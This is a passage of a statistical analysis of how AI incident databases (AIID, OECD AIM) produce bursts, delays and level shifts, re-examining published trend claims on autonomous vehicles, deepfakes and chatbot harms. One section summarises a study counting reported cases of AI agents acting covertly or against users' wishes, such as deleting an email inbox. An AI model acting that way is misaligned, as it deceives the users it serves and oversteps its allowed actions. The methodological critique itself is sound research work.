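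The coefficient λ is not a direct measurement of transmission either. If warm weather raises the counts for several weeks and the model has no term for temperature, λ will absorb some of the resulting correlation between weeks. λ also depends on the length of the reporting period. If counts are weekly but an infection takes two weeks to pass from one person to the next, last week's count is a poor measure of how many people are infecting others now. Surveillance teams therefore interpret λ alongside what they know about how the disease spreads.

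### The true polio trend is still unknown

Most analyses that allow for both overdispersion and serial correlation find no significant decline in polio. They are not independent confirmations, because they use almost the same 168 counts and many assume the same autoregressive latent process. If that assumption is wrong, every analysis that makes it could be wrong.

Polio may still have been declining even where the result is non-significant. Every estimate in the table is negative, and the widest interval includes a fall of 14% a year. The re-analyses show only that these counts can't support the certainty of the naive test unless the analyst assumes that dependence between months is weak or brief.

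Another regression on the same series is unlikely to settle the matter, and evidence from outside the counts would help more. Some US polio cases came from the live vaccine rather than wild poliovirus, and laboratory tests can distinguish the two. A fall in wild infections would mean transmission was ending, whereas the number of vaccine cases depends mostly on how many doses doctors give.

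## How AI incident databases create bursts, delays and level shifts

One database entry can lead to more when it prompts an editor to look for similar events, much as one polio case can cause others. Incident counts also have sources of dependence that disease counts lack, such as a change in the software that scans the news.

Mengesha and colleagues describe six steps between a harm and a database entry. Someone must detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, keep a record and report it. The report must then be picked up by the database and accepted as an incident. Small changes at each step compound. If 80% of the events reaching each step passed it, 26% would enter the database. If 85% passed, 38% would enter, and the count would be 44% higher for the same number of harms.

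Such changes take four forms in a monthly series. A burst is a group of entries that arrive together for a shared reason. Smearing spreads entries with a single cause over several months. Truncation makes the latest months look low because some of their incidents haven't reached the database yet. A level shift is a lasting jump in the monthly count.

### Research passes in the AIID

The AI Incident Database blog lists new entries in roundups, which were mostly monthly until July 2024, then covered two months each, and have been quarterly since August 2025. The number of entries per roundup would therefore have grown even if editors had added incidents at a constant pace, and only the quarterly roundups are comparable with each other.

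| Period | New incident IDs | Number | What Atherton says about the batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| August–October 2025 | 1153–1253 | 101 | Some events surfaced late |
| November 2025–January 2026 | 1254–1361 | 108 | Some events are old, including one from 2020 |
| February–April 2026 | 1362–1470 | 109 | Concentrated searches of Balkan and south-east European news |
| May–July 2026 | 1471–1618 | 148 | A research pass on Kosovo, and collections of autonomous vehicle and chatbot cases |

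The pace afterwards was probably a little slower. The newest entry on the AI Incident Database's *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* page was number 1697 on 21 September 2026, and the database's *Chatbot developers* page showed number 1783 on 27 November. That makes at least 165 new IDs in just under four months, or about 128 a quarter.

The jump from 109 to 148 looks significant if entries are independent. The variance of the difference between two independent Poisson counts is the sum of their means, so

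z = (148 − 109) / √(148 + 109) = 2.43

with a p-value of 0.015. The May–July quarter also has three more days, and allowing for them lowers z to 2.16.

But the entries were not independent. Fake election videos prompted Atherton to search the Kosovo press, and that search produced 15 of the entries, with almost consecutive numbers. Without those 15, the later batch has 133 entries, z falls to 1.54, and the increase is no longer significant.

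That comparison is one-sided because targeted searches also added incidents to the earlier batch. Atherton had been looking through Balkan news and fact-checking sites for missed incidents, and at least ten entries in that batch concern Albania, Kosovo, Croatia or Bulgaria. Removing those as well makes the increase significant again. The later batch also contains eight robotaxi incidents and five cases of violence linked to ChatGPT that have closely spaced incident numbers and all happened before May. They appear to be part of the collections Atherton mentions, and if they are removed too, the increase is no longer significant.

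| Entries removed | February–April | May–July | z | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 109 | 148 | 2.43 | 0.015 |
| 15 from Kosovo in the later batch | 109 | 133 | 1.54 | 0.12 |
| Also 10 from the Balkans in the earlier batch | 99 | 133 | 2.23 | 0.026 |
| Also 13 robotaxi and ChatGPT cases in the later batch | 99 | 120 | 1.42 | 0.16 |

None of these rows is the right answer. The Kosovo videos are real incidents, and the database would be worse without them, but nobody searched every country and theme with equal effort in both quarters. Atherton warns readers not to treat such concentrations as measures of how often harm occurred in a country, at a company or during the three months. It is better to keep the entries and allow for a variance larger than Poisson. The difference between 148 and 109 is not significant if its true variance is more than 1.54 times the Poisson value.

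### A small group of contributors

A round of research has a large effect on the counts because few people submit reports to the database. Mengesha and colleagues report that 123 named contributors sent 4,932 (84%) of the 5,866 submissions the AIID had received. Most contributors submit articles they happen to read. Some run keyword alerts, or use language models and Google Translate to find cases in other languages.

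When an active contributor is busy for a few months, the count falls in all of those months. A new contributor who stays can cause a level shift. The four quarterly batches average 39 entries a month. Suppose changes in contributors' effort typically move that figure up or down by 20% (s² = 0.04), and effort has a correlation of 0.7 from one month to the next. The formula for variance inflation in a long series then gives 1 + 39 × 0.04 × 5.67, or about 10, so the true standard error of a trend would be about three times the naive one, even if the harmful events were independent.

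Limited editing time can make counts less variable than Poisson counts, which may explain why the first three batches, of 101, 108 and 109, are so similar. But three Poisson counts with the same mean would be at least this similar about one time in six.

An analyst can check some of this through the AI Incident Database's *Apps and Summaries* page, which links to a leaderboard of the top submitters and a daily calendar of each person's submissions. If entries jump when one person's submissions jump, the increase is weak evidence of a change in how often incidents occur.

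### Old incidents and unfinished months

Incidents added in one research pass have similar entry dates, but their incident dates may be spread out. Of the 15 Kosovo incidents, six happened between August and December 2025, one in April 2026 and eight in May 2026, shortly before the election on 7 June. In a series by incident date, adding them therefore creates a burst in May 2026 and revises the counts for several earlier months.

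Most entries in the May–July batch describe events from before the quarter began:

| Incident date | Entries in the May–July 2026 batch |
|---|---|
| 2020–2024 | 12 |
| 2025 | 41 |
| January–April 2026 | 35 |
| May–July 2026 | 56 |
| No full date in the list | 4 |

A chart by entry date would place all 148 in mid-2026. A chart by incident date would understate the latest months, which are still incomplete. Among the entries up to the July cut-off, 28 had dates in May, 13 in June and 15 in July. A naive comparison of May with June gives a significant fall (z = −2.3). Part of the fall comes from the Kosovo pass and part from truncation, because editors had less time to find the June incidents.

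Truncation in the last few months can create a false trend across a much longer series. Suppose a database will eventually hold exactly 40 incidents for each of 24 months, but editors have so far entered only 80% of the incidents from the third-last month, 70% from the second-last and 50% from the last. The last three counts are then 32, 28 and 20, and a Poisson regression on all 24 months gives a decline of 11% a year with a p-value of 0.04, although the true monthly count is constant.

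Delays can arise before an incident's link to AI is known or after the incident has been reported. In September 2026 editors added the case of a police lieutenant in Kechi, Kansas, who used a licence-plate reader system to follow his estranged wife. A local broadcaster had reported his arrest in October 2022, almost four years earlier. The same month, editors added an October 2024 knife attack on three children in Zürich. The crime was known at once, but the link to AI came from an indictment that described how the attacker used ChatGPT to plan it.

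The AIID's chart of reporting lag shows the time from an incident to its first published report, so the Kansas case would have a short lag. An analyst who used the chart to estimate how many recent incidents are missing from the database would leave out the time editors take to find a report, which can be the longer delay.

The Kansas case may also have come from a themed search, because another entry from the same week concerns a Californian officer who misused the same company's plate readers. The welcome page shows the date 16 September 2026 beside the Kansas article, almost four years after the broadcaster published it, so anyone who collected dates from that page would put a 2022 story in 2026.

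Some incident dates are also imprecise. Two entries in the May–July batch are dated 1 January 2020, one for a fraud against a man in Somerset and one for a company's dashcams. If editors use 1 January when they know only the year, the January counts will be too high, and a seasonal term in the model could fit the excess as if it were a real yearly cycle.

#### Yearly totals that keep changing

Late entries also change totals that others have already published. Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly statistical report that uses AIID data, first listed 123 incidents for 2023 and a year later listed 149, an increase of 21%. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) includes a note that past years' numbers continue to change.

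TechRound reported that the news site Cybernews had counted 346 incidents for 2025, and the AI Index later gave 362. The difference may come from late entries, different counting rules or both. Neither figure is final, because the May–July 2026 batch alone added 41 incidents from 2025. If the AI Index also counted by incident date, those entries would raise its total to 403.

A fair comparison uses totals counted equally long after each year ended, such as each year's total as of the following April. Comparing a new total with an older year's revised total tends to understate growth, because there has been more time to add incidents to the older year's total.

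#### When editors combine cases

How editors define a single incident can shift the level of counts in a narrow category. The "Quantum AI" investment scam began around 2020 and has used fake celebrity endorsements in many countries. In the roundup for August to October 2025, Atherton described work to make Incident 1236 a central record linking the scattered reports of this scam. If editors attach new cases to that record, the count of deepfake scams will fall even if fraud does not.

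They have not always done so. In June 2026 a fake video of the Irish prime minister promoted the same scheme and received its own number, 1549. The counting rule may therefore vary from case to case, which adds noise to the category and makes any level shift harder to date.

### How one event becomes several AIM entries

The AIM has much shorter entry delays because its software runs every day on events from one to four days earlier. It attaches new articles to an existing event for four days, and the OECD acknowledges that later articles are likely to become a separate event. A final merging step compares each new event with the ten most similar ones already in the AIM, but it misses some duplicates.

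A serious incident can produce news for years, as families sue, regulators investigate and courts rule. On 2 December 2026 the OECD monitor added an entry about Anthropic's use of pirated books and the $1.5 billion settlement it had reached with authors in September 2025. The article behind the new entry was about a Croatian novelist whose work was among the books.

Duplicates also appear within the four-day window. The OECD monitor has two entries dated 12 September 2026 for the same public call by AI company leaders to slow down development.

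Mengesha and colleagues searched the AIM for US cases in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and articles about the general problem, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. A naive comparison of the two years gives a z-statistic of 7.5 for the entries and 1.0 for the cases. The cases are too few to establish a trend in either direction.

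#### What smearing does to a trend test

Suppose an average of λ independent events happen each month, and each produces two entries at once and one more in each of the next two months. The monthly count then has a mean of 4λ and a variance of 6λ. Counts in neighbouring months have a correlation of 0.5, counts two months apart have a correlation of 0.33, and counts further apart are uncorrelated.

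The overdispersion is only 1.5, but the variance inflation for a slow trend is 4. It follows from a simple formula, where K is the number of entries that an event eventually produces:

variance inflation factor = average of K² / average of K

The formula does not include the timing of the entries, so four entries in one month raise a trend test's false-positive rate as much as four entries spread over several months, provided the series is much longer than the delay. But a quasi-Poisson correction fully accounts for this effect only when all four entries arrive in the same month. With the delays in this example, a Poisson test finds a false trend 33% of the time and a quasi-Poisson test 23% of the time.

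Uneven coverage increases the variance inflation. If half of all events produce one entry and half produce seven, the average is still four, but the inflation rises to 6.25. News coverage is very uneven, so a few famous cases can account for most of the variance.

The formula also assumes that K stays stable. If journalists start returning to each case more often, the count rises even if the number of events does not. Correcting the standard error cannot fix this, because the number of entries really is increasing.

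### Changes in the AIM's software and coverage

The AIM's largest documented change came in November 2024. Until then, according to OECD's *Event Registry data*, a language model called RoBERTa classified whether a sentence described an AI incident involving a pair of names in it, such as a carmaker and its driving software. Its developers trained it on 766 positive and 996 negative examples.

The new system sends a summary of each event to GPT-4o mini, which filters out unrelated events. GPT-4o then checks the rest. The models also classify the individual articles, and the system uses the majority label.

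A small change in the software's accuracy can change the count a lot, because most AI news describes no incident. Suppose the software processes 1,000 events a day, of which 10 are real incidents, and catches 9 of them. If it also wrongly accepts 1% of the other 990, it records about 19 entries a day. If it accepts 2%, it records about 29, a rise of roughly 50%. The old model had a precision of 89% (89% of what it flagged was correct), but the test set was mostly incidents, so its precision on ordinary news could have been very different.

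A level shift of this kind is easy to mistake for growth. If a database averages 30 entries a month for one year and 36 a month the next year, a Poisson regression gives a growth rate of 15% a year (p = 0.03), although the count was flat within each year.

The OECD is re-annotating older entries with the new method to make the series consistent. Until it finishes, the size and position of the break depend on when the analyst downloaded the data. Mengesha and colleagues found that the AIM has no bulk download and exports at most 100 results at a time, which makes it harder for outsiders to keep copies of earlier versions.

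At least one other change seems to have no published date. The methodology page describes three classes: incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The explanations attached to entries from September and December 2026 also refer to "Complementary Information" and "Beneficial Use". If some articles that the software would once have classified as hazards now go into those two classes, the hazard count has shifted down.

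The documentation is also unclear about languages and sources. The description of the old system refers to 150,000 English articles a day. The current methodology page gives the same number but describes the articles as world news, and another OECD page describes 150,000 sources and more than a million stories a day. These may be loose descriptions of one unchanged feed, or the feed may have expanded, which would raise the count. The OECD gives no date that an analyst could use to test for an expansion.

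The AIM's total can even fall:

| Newest entry on the page | Total incidents and hazards | Average change per day since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 14 September 2026 | 17,629 | |
| 16 September 2026 | 17,048 | −291 |
| 4 October 2026 | 18,100 | +58 |
| 10 November 2026 | 18,935 | +23 |
| 2 December 2026 | 19,565 | +29 |

The OECD does not explain the loss of 581 entries. The loss was probably temporary, because the total rose by an average of 24 a day between 14 September and 4 October, close to the later pace. An analyst who calculated monthly additions by subtracting one total from the next could mistake the drop and recovery for a change in the number of incidents. Counting entries by date from a single download is safer, although it would still miss any entries absent from the database that day.

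### Changes in reporting rules

Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more reliable than levels, because a stable bias cancels out when an analyst compares two periods. They add that this holds only if the method of measurement stays fixed. A new legal duty to report breaks this condition, even when it improves the data.

Crashes of automated vehicles are the clearest case. Mengesha and colleagues place crash filings in their strongest class of evidence, above news databases. In the United States, these filings come under an order that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration issued in 2021 and amended in April 2023 and in 2025. The 2025 amendment set a damage threshold of $1,000 for minor crashes of automated vehicles. It also ended the requirement to report driver-assistance crashes when the only reason for reporting was that a vehicle needed towing. The number of filings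 can therefore drop in mid-2025 even if safety has not improved. Counting only crashes that every version of the order covers, such as fatal ones, would give a more consistent series.

Legal duties for other AI systems are newer. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, note that incident reporting for AI does not yet operate on a wide scale. Mengesha and colleagues list the main laws as of May 2026:

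| Law | Who must report | What they must report |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems, and providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents |
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | A handful of frontier developers | Catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | A handful of frontier developers | Similar events |

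None of the three laws requires authorities to publish the individual reports, so they may have little immediate effect on the AIID or the AIM. They could still affect both indirectly, if a company announces an incident that it must report anyway or if journalists obtain a filing. The count would then rise gradually after the law takes effect instead of jumping on the first day.

Voluntary disclosure can have a larger effect. In September 2026, OpenAI introduced a disclosure framework and spoke of dozens of incidents involving its AI agents. Days later, the news outlet Axios reported at least tens of thousands of incidents across OpenAI and other companies, according to *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, 2026). Most were not known to have caused harm outside the companies' systems.

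How much such a disclosure changes a database depends on how editors count it. Tens of thousands of separate entries would outnumber everything the AIID has collected, while a single entry would hardly be visible. When OpenAI published estimates in October 2025 of how many ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal thinking, the editors added a single entry. Mengesha and colleagues later estimated the number of harmful conversations behind the AIID's entries on chatbots and self-harm. From 2024 to 2025, the number of these entries rose from 2 to 12, while the estimated number of conversations rose from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025, almost entirely because of the OpenAI entry and one other.

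The table matches each practice with its statistical form and the mistake it can cause in a naive trend test.

| Practice | Form in the monthly series | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| AIID search for one country or theme | Burst by entry date | Growth if the search comes late in the series, decline if it comes early |
| AIID contributor busy or absent for months | Long burst or dip | Standard error too small |
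| AIID entry of old events, counted by entry date | Smearing | Changes in harm appear later than they happened |
| AIID entry of old events, counted by incident date | Truncation | False decline in recent months |
| AIID cases combined into one record | Level shift down | False decline in that category |
| AIM entries from follow-up coverage | Smearing | Standard error too small, and false growth if coverage per event rises |
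| AIM change of classifier or news feed | Level shift up or down | A single step looks like a steady trend |
| New duty to report, or a company disclosure | Level shift or burst | More disclosure looks like more harm |
| Narrower duty to report | Level shift down | Less disclosure looks like less harm |

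## Published trend findings on AI incidents, re-examined

Most published claims about growth in AI incidents compare totals, and the few formal tests treat monthly or even daily counts as independent. The published numbers are usually enough to calculate how much serial correlation would overturn a result. Below, "recalculated" marks a figure that is not in the published analysis. Many of these figures assume a particular latent process, so they show how such a process would affect a result but are not evidence that it exists.

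### Yearly totals from the AI Index

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives 362 AIID incidents for 2025, up from 233 in 2024. Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, add the 2023 count of 149 and call the series an acceleration of documented harm. The count grew by 56% from 2023 to 2024 and by 55% from 2024 to 2025, so the percentage growth did not accelerate.

Neither work fits a model or tests the increase. If incidents are independent, the z-statistic for the last increase, from 233 to 362, is (362 − 233)/√(362 + 233) = 5.3, and chance alone would be very unlikely to produce it.

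A latent process lowers z. Suppose the expected count was the same throughout 2024 and 2025 apart from a latent factor with variance s² and a correlation of 0.7 between neighbouring months. The variance of the difference between the two years' counts is then about 595 + 55,400 × s², where 595 is the Poisson part. If s² is 0.067, which means a typical monthly swing of 26%, z falls to 1.96. The table gives the same calculation for each pair of years.

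| Years compared | Growth | z, independent incidents | Monthly swing that lowers z to 1.96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 and 2024 | 56% | 4.3 | 25% |
| 2024 and 2025 | 55% | 5.3 | 26% |
| 2023 and 2025 | 143% | 9.4 | 49% |

A swing of 26% is plausible. The AIID's four quarterly batches from August 2025 to July 2026 have 3.9 times the variance of Poisson counts. If the correlation is 0.7, that corresponds to a swing of about 22%, which would make z for the last step 2.3. This estimate is rough because it uses only four numbers, counts incidents by entry date, and includes any real growth in the swing.

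The two-year increase from 2023 to 2025 is much harder to explain with a process that returns to a fixed level. But if the level follows a random walk with monthly shocks of 10%, the recalculated z for the increase is 1.9, just short of significance.

Revisions also affect the growth rates. The 149 incidents for 2023 are a revised total, while 233 and 362 are first counts. The first count for 2023 was 123, so on the fairer comparison of first counts, growth slowed from 89% to 55%.

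Stanford HAI warns that AIID coverage leans towards English-language media and highly visible incidents. It also reports that the AIM reached a monthly peak of 435 incidents in January 2026, when the six-month average was 326. It concludes that both databases show a sharp and consistent increase. A Poisson count with a mean of 326 has a standard deviation of 18, so the peak is six standard deviations above the average and must reflect rapid growth, a burst or both. Because both databases depend on the news, they share much of their source material, and their agreement is not independent confirmation.

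Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, reports that incidents in which malicious actors used AI rose eightfold from 2022, while AI-generated misinformation and discrimination declined in 2025. An eightfold rise in three years remains significant even if the underlying level drifts randomly. With monthly shocks of 10%, the recalculated z is above 3 even if there were only 15 such incidents in 2022. This z somewhat overstates the evidence, because malicious use was the fastest-growing of several categories, and the fastest-growing of several randomly drifting series will often appear to have a trend. A language model assigned the categories, and Booth notes that researchers had not yet fully validated it.

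### Forecasts to 2030

In January 2026, a team that had started its work at a forecasting hackathon predicted that the AIID would record 6 to 11 times as many incidents a year by 2030. The team fitted a Poisson regression to yearly totals from the 1990s to 2025, scaling up the count for the unfinished year from the months available. The model allows a different growth rate from 2021, when recorded incidents began to rise faster, and gives recent years extra weight. The team calculated a 90% range for the forecast by running random simulations with slightly different assumptions.

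A 6- to 11-fold rise in five years is growth of 43% to 62% a year, so the forecast mostly extends the recent trend. The regression assumes that incidents occur independently, which gives a yearly total of 362 a standard deviation of about 5%. The standard deviation would be about 17% with a latent factor large enough to account for the latest rise in the AI Index count.

That difference grows for forecasts further ahead. The predicted growth depends mainly on the five yearly totals from 2021 to 2025. If each has an error of 17%, a recalculated 90% range for 2030 runs from about half the central forecast to twice it, or roughly 4 to 16 times the 2025 level. This simple calculation ignores the extra weight on recent years, and a level that wanders over time would widen the range further.

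The team also backtested the model by training it on earlier years and comparing its predictions with the totals for 2022 to 2024. The model did much better than a simple extension of the recent average in 2024, when incidents surged, but it did not beat that baseline in every year. The team then used the errors to adjust the forecast range.

This adjustment is the forecast's best protection against serial correlation, because actual forecast errors include the swings that a Poisson model leaves out. But three years are too few to check a 90% range, because a range that covers the true value only 60% of the time would still cover all three years 22% of the time if the years were independent. The team also chose 2021 for the bend after seeing the whole series, so the years used to test the model had already helped shape it.

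If growth is even and starts from 362, the forecast implies 518 to 585 incidents in 2026. So far the AIID is slightly below that range. Its incident numbers rose from 1253 at the end of October 2025 to 1783 on 27 November 2026, a pace of about 490 a year. The two counts are not quite comparable, because the AIID pace includes old incidents that editors added late and misses 2026 incidents that they have yet to find.

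The team says it forecasts recorded incidents rather than harm, and that the model assumes growth will continue indefinitely. It adds that one person compiled half of the database's reports, so this person's habits can affect the whole series.

*Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (2025) applies exponential smoothing to monthly AIM counts from January 2018 to October 2024. This method gives recent months the most weight and suits a series whose level wanders over time, so it does not require the monthly counts to be independent. The average scenario projects about 1,000 incidents and hazards a month by 2030, and the worst projects more than 2,500.

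By late 2026 the AIM was already adding about 870 entries a month. The data behind the scenarios end one month before the AIM replaced its classifier, so the faster growth could come from more incidents, more news about hazards or the new classifier. Mengesha and colleagues found that hazards made up 5,312 of the AIM's 14,530 entries. No method of handling serial correlation in the old series could have predicted the change in how the AIM counts.

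### Tests on other collections of incidents

The most extreme p-values come from a series only five months long. For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched the social network X for evidence of AI systems acting covertly or against their users' wishes. They found 698 separate incidents between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026. The last 32 days had 319 incidents, 4.9 times as many as the 65 in the first 32 days.

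They compared the daily counts in these two periods with a Mann–Whitney test, which uses ranks, and a Welch t-test, which uses averages. The p-values were about 5 × 10⁻¹² and 9 × 10⁻¹³. Both tests treat the 64 days as independent, so neither allows for a product launch or a popular topic that raises the count for weeks.

The rise is still hard to dismiss. With each 32-day period counted as a single observation, the recalculated increase stops being significant only if the expected count in a typical month is above or below its long-run level by a factor of about 1.8. Five months of data can't rule out a swing that large, nor can they distinguish steady growth from a jump that followed the arrival of a popular new AI agent.

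Shaffer Shane and colleagues merged posts about the same event, including 112 about one deleted email inbox, so that a viral story was not counted many times. They also compared the rise in incidents with online discussion. Posts related to scheming increased 1.7-fold and negative posts about AI 1.3-fold, so general attention explains only part of the growth. Neither comparison measures how much people were using AI agents.

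Other works describe trends without testing them. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examines 1,331 incidents involving children from three databases, including the AIID and the AIM. It describes low, flat counts until the mid-2010s, a sharp rise from about 2020 and faster growth after 2022. The AIID opened only in 2020, so its editors had to search for earlier incidents after the fact, and part of the rise around 2020 may have occurred because older incidents were harder to find. The paper acknowledges that visible and socially alarming harms are especially likely to surface.

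When counts are small, researchers may also offer explanations for changes that could be due to chance. Wei and Zhou (2022), in *AI Ethics Issues in Real World*, studied 150 incidents from 2010 to 2021. The counts peaked in 2016, declined until 2019 and reached a new high in 2020. Wei and Zhou suggested that the 2016 peak might reflect AI's rapid development around the time the program AlphaGo beat a Go champion.

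With an average of 12.5 incidents a year, Poisson counts would typically vary by 3 or 4 from year to year even if the underlying rate stayed constant.

Shares avoid one of these problems, because a general surge in reporting raises the counts in every category together. De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, used yearly shares to argue that workplace incidents from AI that is too "fast" declined, while those from AI that is too "imaginative" rose after 2022. They counted tasks within incidents, and their 378 tasks came from only 179 incidents. Tasks from the same incident are not independent, so the variance of a share could be about twice what a formula that assumes independence gives. Increased press interest in one kind of failure, such as invented legal citations, would also change the shares.

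### Autonomous vehicles: one subject, several trends

Abraham and colleagues did the most detailed statistical analysis of AIID counts. The 75 autonomous vehicle incidents in their data fall between July 2014 and February 2025, and 57% of the 128 months have none. They report several trends for these vehicles.

| What the trend describes | Model | Trend | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents by incident date | Negative binomial | Multiplied by 1.436 every 37 months | 0.007 |
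| Incidents, 2014–2025 | Straight line | +0.006 a month | 0.775 |
| Incidents weighted by severity | Straight line | +0.011 a month | 0.078 |
| Probably reports by report date | Not stated with the result | Rate ratio of 0.357 | Below 0.001 |
| Incidents per million miles, 2020–2024 | Straight line | −0.023 a month | 0.274 |

#### How much correlation would remove the increase

The first result is growth of about 12% a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 3% to 22%. The negative binomial model treats months as independent, and its dispersion parameter of 0.5 corresponds to s².

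At the paper's average of 0.62 incidents a month, this makes the variance 1.31 times its Poisson value. The z-statistic is 2.71, and the variance would have to increase by another factor of 1.9 to reduce that statistic to 1.96. Under the inflation formula for a slow trend, an increase that large requires a latent correlation of 0.66 between neighbouring months.

An analyst would probably not notice such a correlation, because the correlation in the counts would be only about 0.16, inside the 95% band of ±0.18 for 128 independent months. The result does not depend much on the dispersion parameter. The raw variance of 0.75 suggests an s² of about 0.34, which would require a latent correlation of 0.75 and produce a correlation of 0.13 in the counts.

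None of this shows that the latent correlation is that high, but the authors' forecasting model also points to some persistence. They chose an ARIMA(0,1,1) model, in which each month's shock shifts the level, and estimated a coefficient of −0.954. They interpret this to mean that shocks disappear almost completely within a month. But the remaining 4.6% of each shock is permanent, so the model contains a stochastic trend.

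These small permanent changes add up over 128 months. The fitted trend rises from about 0.3 to 1.1 incidents a month. In a recalculation using the ARIMA model without drift, about one series in six rises or falls by at least that much. The one-in-six figure is uncertain because the moving-average coefficient is close to −1, the value at which the level would not wander.

#### Results that do not fit together

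The straight-line fit has a p-value of 0.775, which seems to be a reason to doubt the increase. Abraham and colleagues say that this result is not directly comparable with the first, because one model uses standardised time and the other uses months. But changing the unit of time can't explain the difference between the results, because it multiplies the slope and its standard error by the same number, leaving the p-value unchanged.

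The slope and its p-value also appear inconsistent. An increase of 0.006 a month adds up to 0.77 over 128 months, almost exactly the increase in the negative binomial model. With a variance of 0.75, the recalculated standard error is about 0.002, which gives a z-statistic of about 3, whereas a p-value of 0.775 implies about 0.3. Either the p-value is wrong or it belongs to a different series, so it does not show that the count was flat.

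The rate ratio of 0.357, by contrast, indicates a decline. It appears in a comparison with deepfakes and probably describes the 565 reports, since the paper elsewhere reports a decline when counting by report date. The paper's two overdispersion figures support this reading. One part gives a variance 12 to 14 times the mean, while another gives a ratio of 1.2 for incidents counted by incident date.

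A count of reports has much stronger dependence. Each incident has 7.5 reports on average, and the average delay is 170 days, so one crash can affect the counts in many months. If the number of reports per incident is stable and crashes are independent, the variance inflation is at least 7.5. A decline could also mean that the most heavily reported crashes happened early.

The authors suggest that growth in driving, not growth in risk, explains the number of incidents. That is plausible, but the trend in incidents per mile is too uncertain to show whether they are right. It is based on 39 incidents and 23.4 million miles driven in California, and the recalculated 95% interval for the change over four years runs from a fall larger than the average rate to a rise of about half that rate. As the authors point out, the rate also divides incidents from several places by miles from California alone.

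### Deepfakes and the effect of new policies

Abraham and colleagues found 296 deepfake incidents between March 2017 and September 2025. The average rose from 0.2 incidents a month before July 2020 to 13.2 a month between February and September 2025. A stationary latent process is very unlikely to produce a rise of this size. Even if the level wanders with monthly shocks of 10%, the recalculated z-statistic is above 4. The growth in recorded deepfake incidents is therefore the best-supported trend in the paper, though some of it may be growth in reporting.

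The regression tests only whether incidents grew faster than the popularity of deepfake software, after an adjustment for Google searches. Its linear time term has a p-value of 0.526, and its squared time term, which would indicate acceleration, has a p-value of 0.055.

The authors set the dispersion parameter to 1.5, although 0.5 fitted the counts better, because the smaller value left too little structure in the residuals for the next stage of the analysis. The larger value happens to offset some of the serial correlation that the model ignores. At 6.5 incidents a month, the average since March 2022, the estimate of a slow trend has about the same variance with a dispersion of 1.5 and independent months as with a dispersion of 0.5 and a latent correlation of 0.5. If the latent correlation were 0.7, the recalculated p-value for acceleration would be about 0.15.

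The authors next looked for breaks in the residuals with PELT, an algorithm that divides a series into stretches with different averages. PELT assumes independent observations, as they note, so it can mistake a slow swing for a break. They dated the main break to March 2022 and linked it to the release of tools such as Roop, which they elsewhere credit with a surge in 2023. When they varied how quickly the exposure measure discounts old software, the break moved to September 2021 or February 2022, so the exact start of the rise in incidents is uncertain, although the rise itself is clear.

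#### Testing policies with six months of data

Abraham and colleagues tested whether policies helped by comparing the average residual in the three months before each of 22 events with the average in the three months after. They chose this window based on how quickly the signal's autocorrelation faded, then applied t-tests. A t-test treats the six months as six independent observations, but choosing the window this way does not remove the correlation between months within it.

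If neighbouring months have a correlation of 0.5, the recalculated false-positive rate is about 13% instead of 5%. It rises to about 20% for the six-month windows used for groups of policies. The paper's adjustment for multiple testing accounts for the number of tests but not for the correlation between months within each test.

The strongest claim of success concerns TikTok, which updated its policy on synthetic media in August 2020. The test showed a large fall in risk (adjusted p = 0.002). But the database has only about 0.3 deepfake incidents a month for that period, or about two in the six months around the update. If both came before the update, an exact test would give a p-value of 0.5. A p-value of 0.002 would require at least ten incidents before the update and none after.

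The small p-value probably comes from taking logarithms of counts that are mostly zero. Months without incidents then have nearly identical values, which makes the result look far more precise than the data justify. This test gives little support to the paper's conclusion that early action by platforms reduced risk. The paper calls its comparisons descriptive, because policies do not start at random times and other events can fall in the same window.

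Their forecasts also vary widely with the assumed serial dependence. Three models fitted to the same deepfake counts predict 2.6, 8.8 and 16.4 incidents a month over the following year. The lowest forecast comes from a model in which counts return towards an earlier average, the middle one from a model in which the level can drift, and the highest from a model in which the recent trend continues.

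### News reports against mandatory collision reports

California offers a rare chance to compare the AIID with a more complete record, because companies that test autonomous vehicles on its public roads must report every collision to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within ten days. Abraham and colleagues compared the two monthly series from January 2019 to February 2025. They describe this period as 85 months, but it spans 74.

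The correlation was 0.123. Shifting one series by up to six months raised it to at most 0.199, which was still not significant, so a simple reporting delay does not explain the mismatch. Each month was also sorted into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion", first with one series and then with the other. The phases matched in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa was 0.062, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 perfect agreement.

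Both figures make the AIID look somewhat worse than it is. It records only zero to four incidents a month, so even a random sample of collisions would correlate only loosely with the DMV series. If the AIID captured a random 8% of about nine collisions a month, with a monthly standard deviation of 5 collisions, the recalculated correlation would be about 0.4. With 85 independent months, the 95% interval around the observed correlation runs from −0.09 to 0.33, so the match is still worse than random sampling would produce. Kappa could not have exceeded about 0.4, because the 46 months with no AIID incidents fall into a phase that the DMV series never enters.

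Cruise, a robotaxi company, suspended its operations in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. In the DMV data, its collisions fell from between six and eight a month to nearly zero. In the AIID series, however, the average for all companies rose slightly over the next six months, which the paper attributes to a spike in media coverage. The rise was not statistically significant, but the series shows no sign of the fall in Cruise's collisions.

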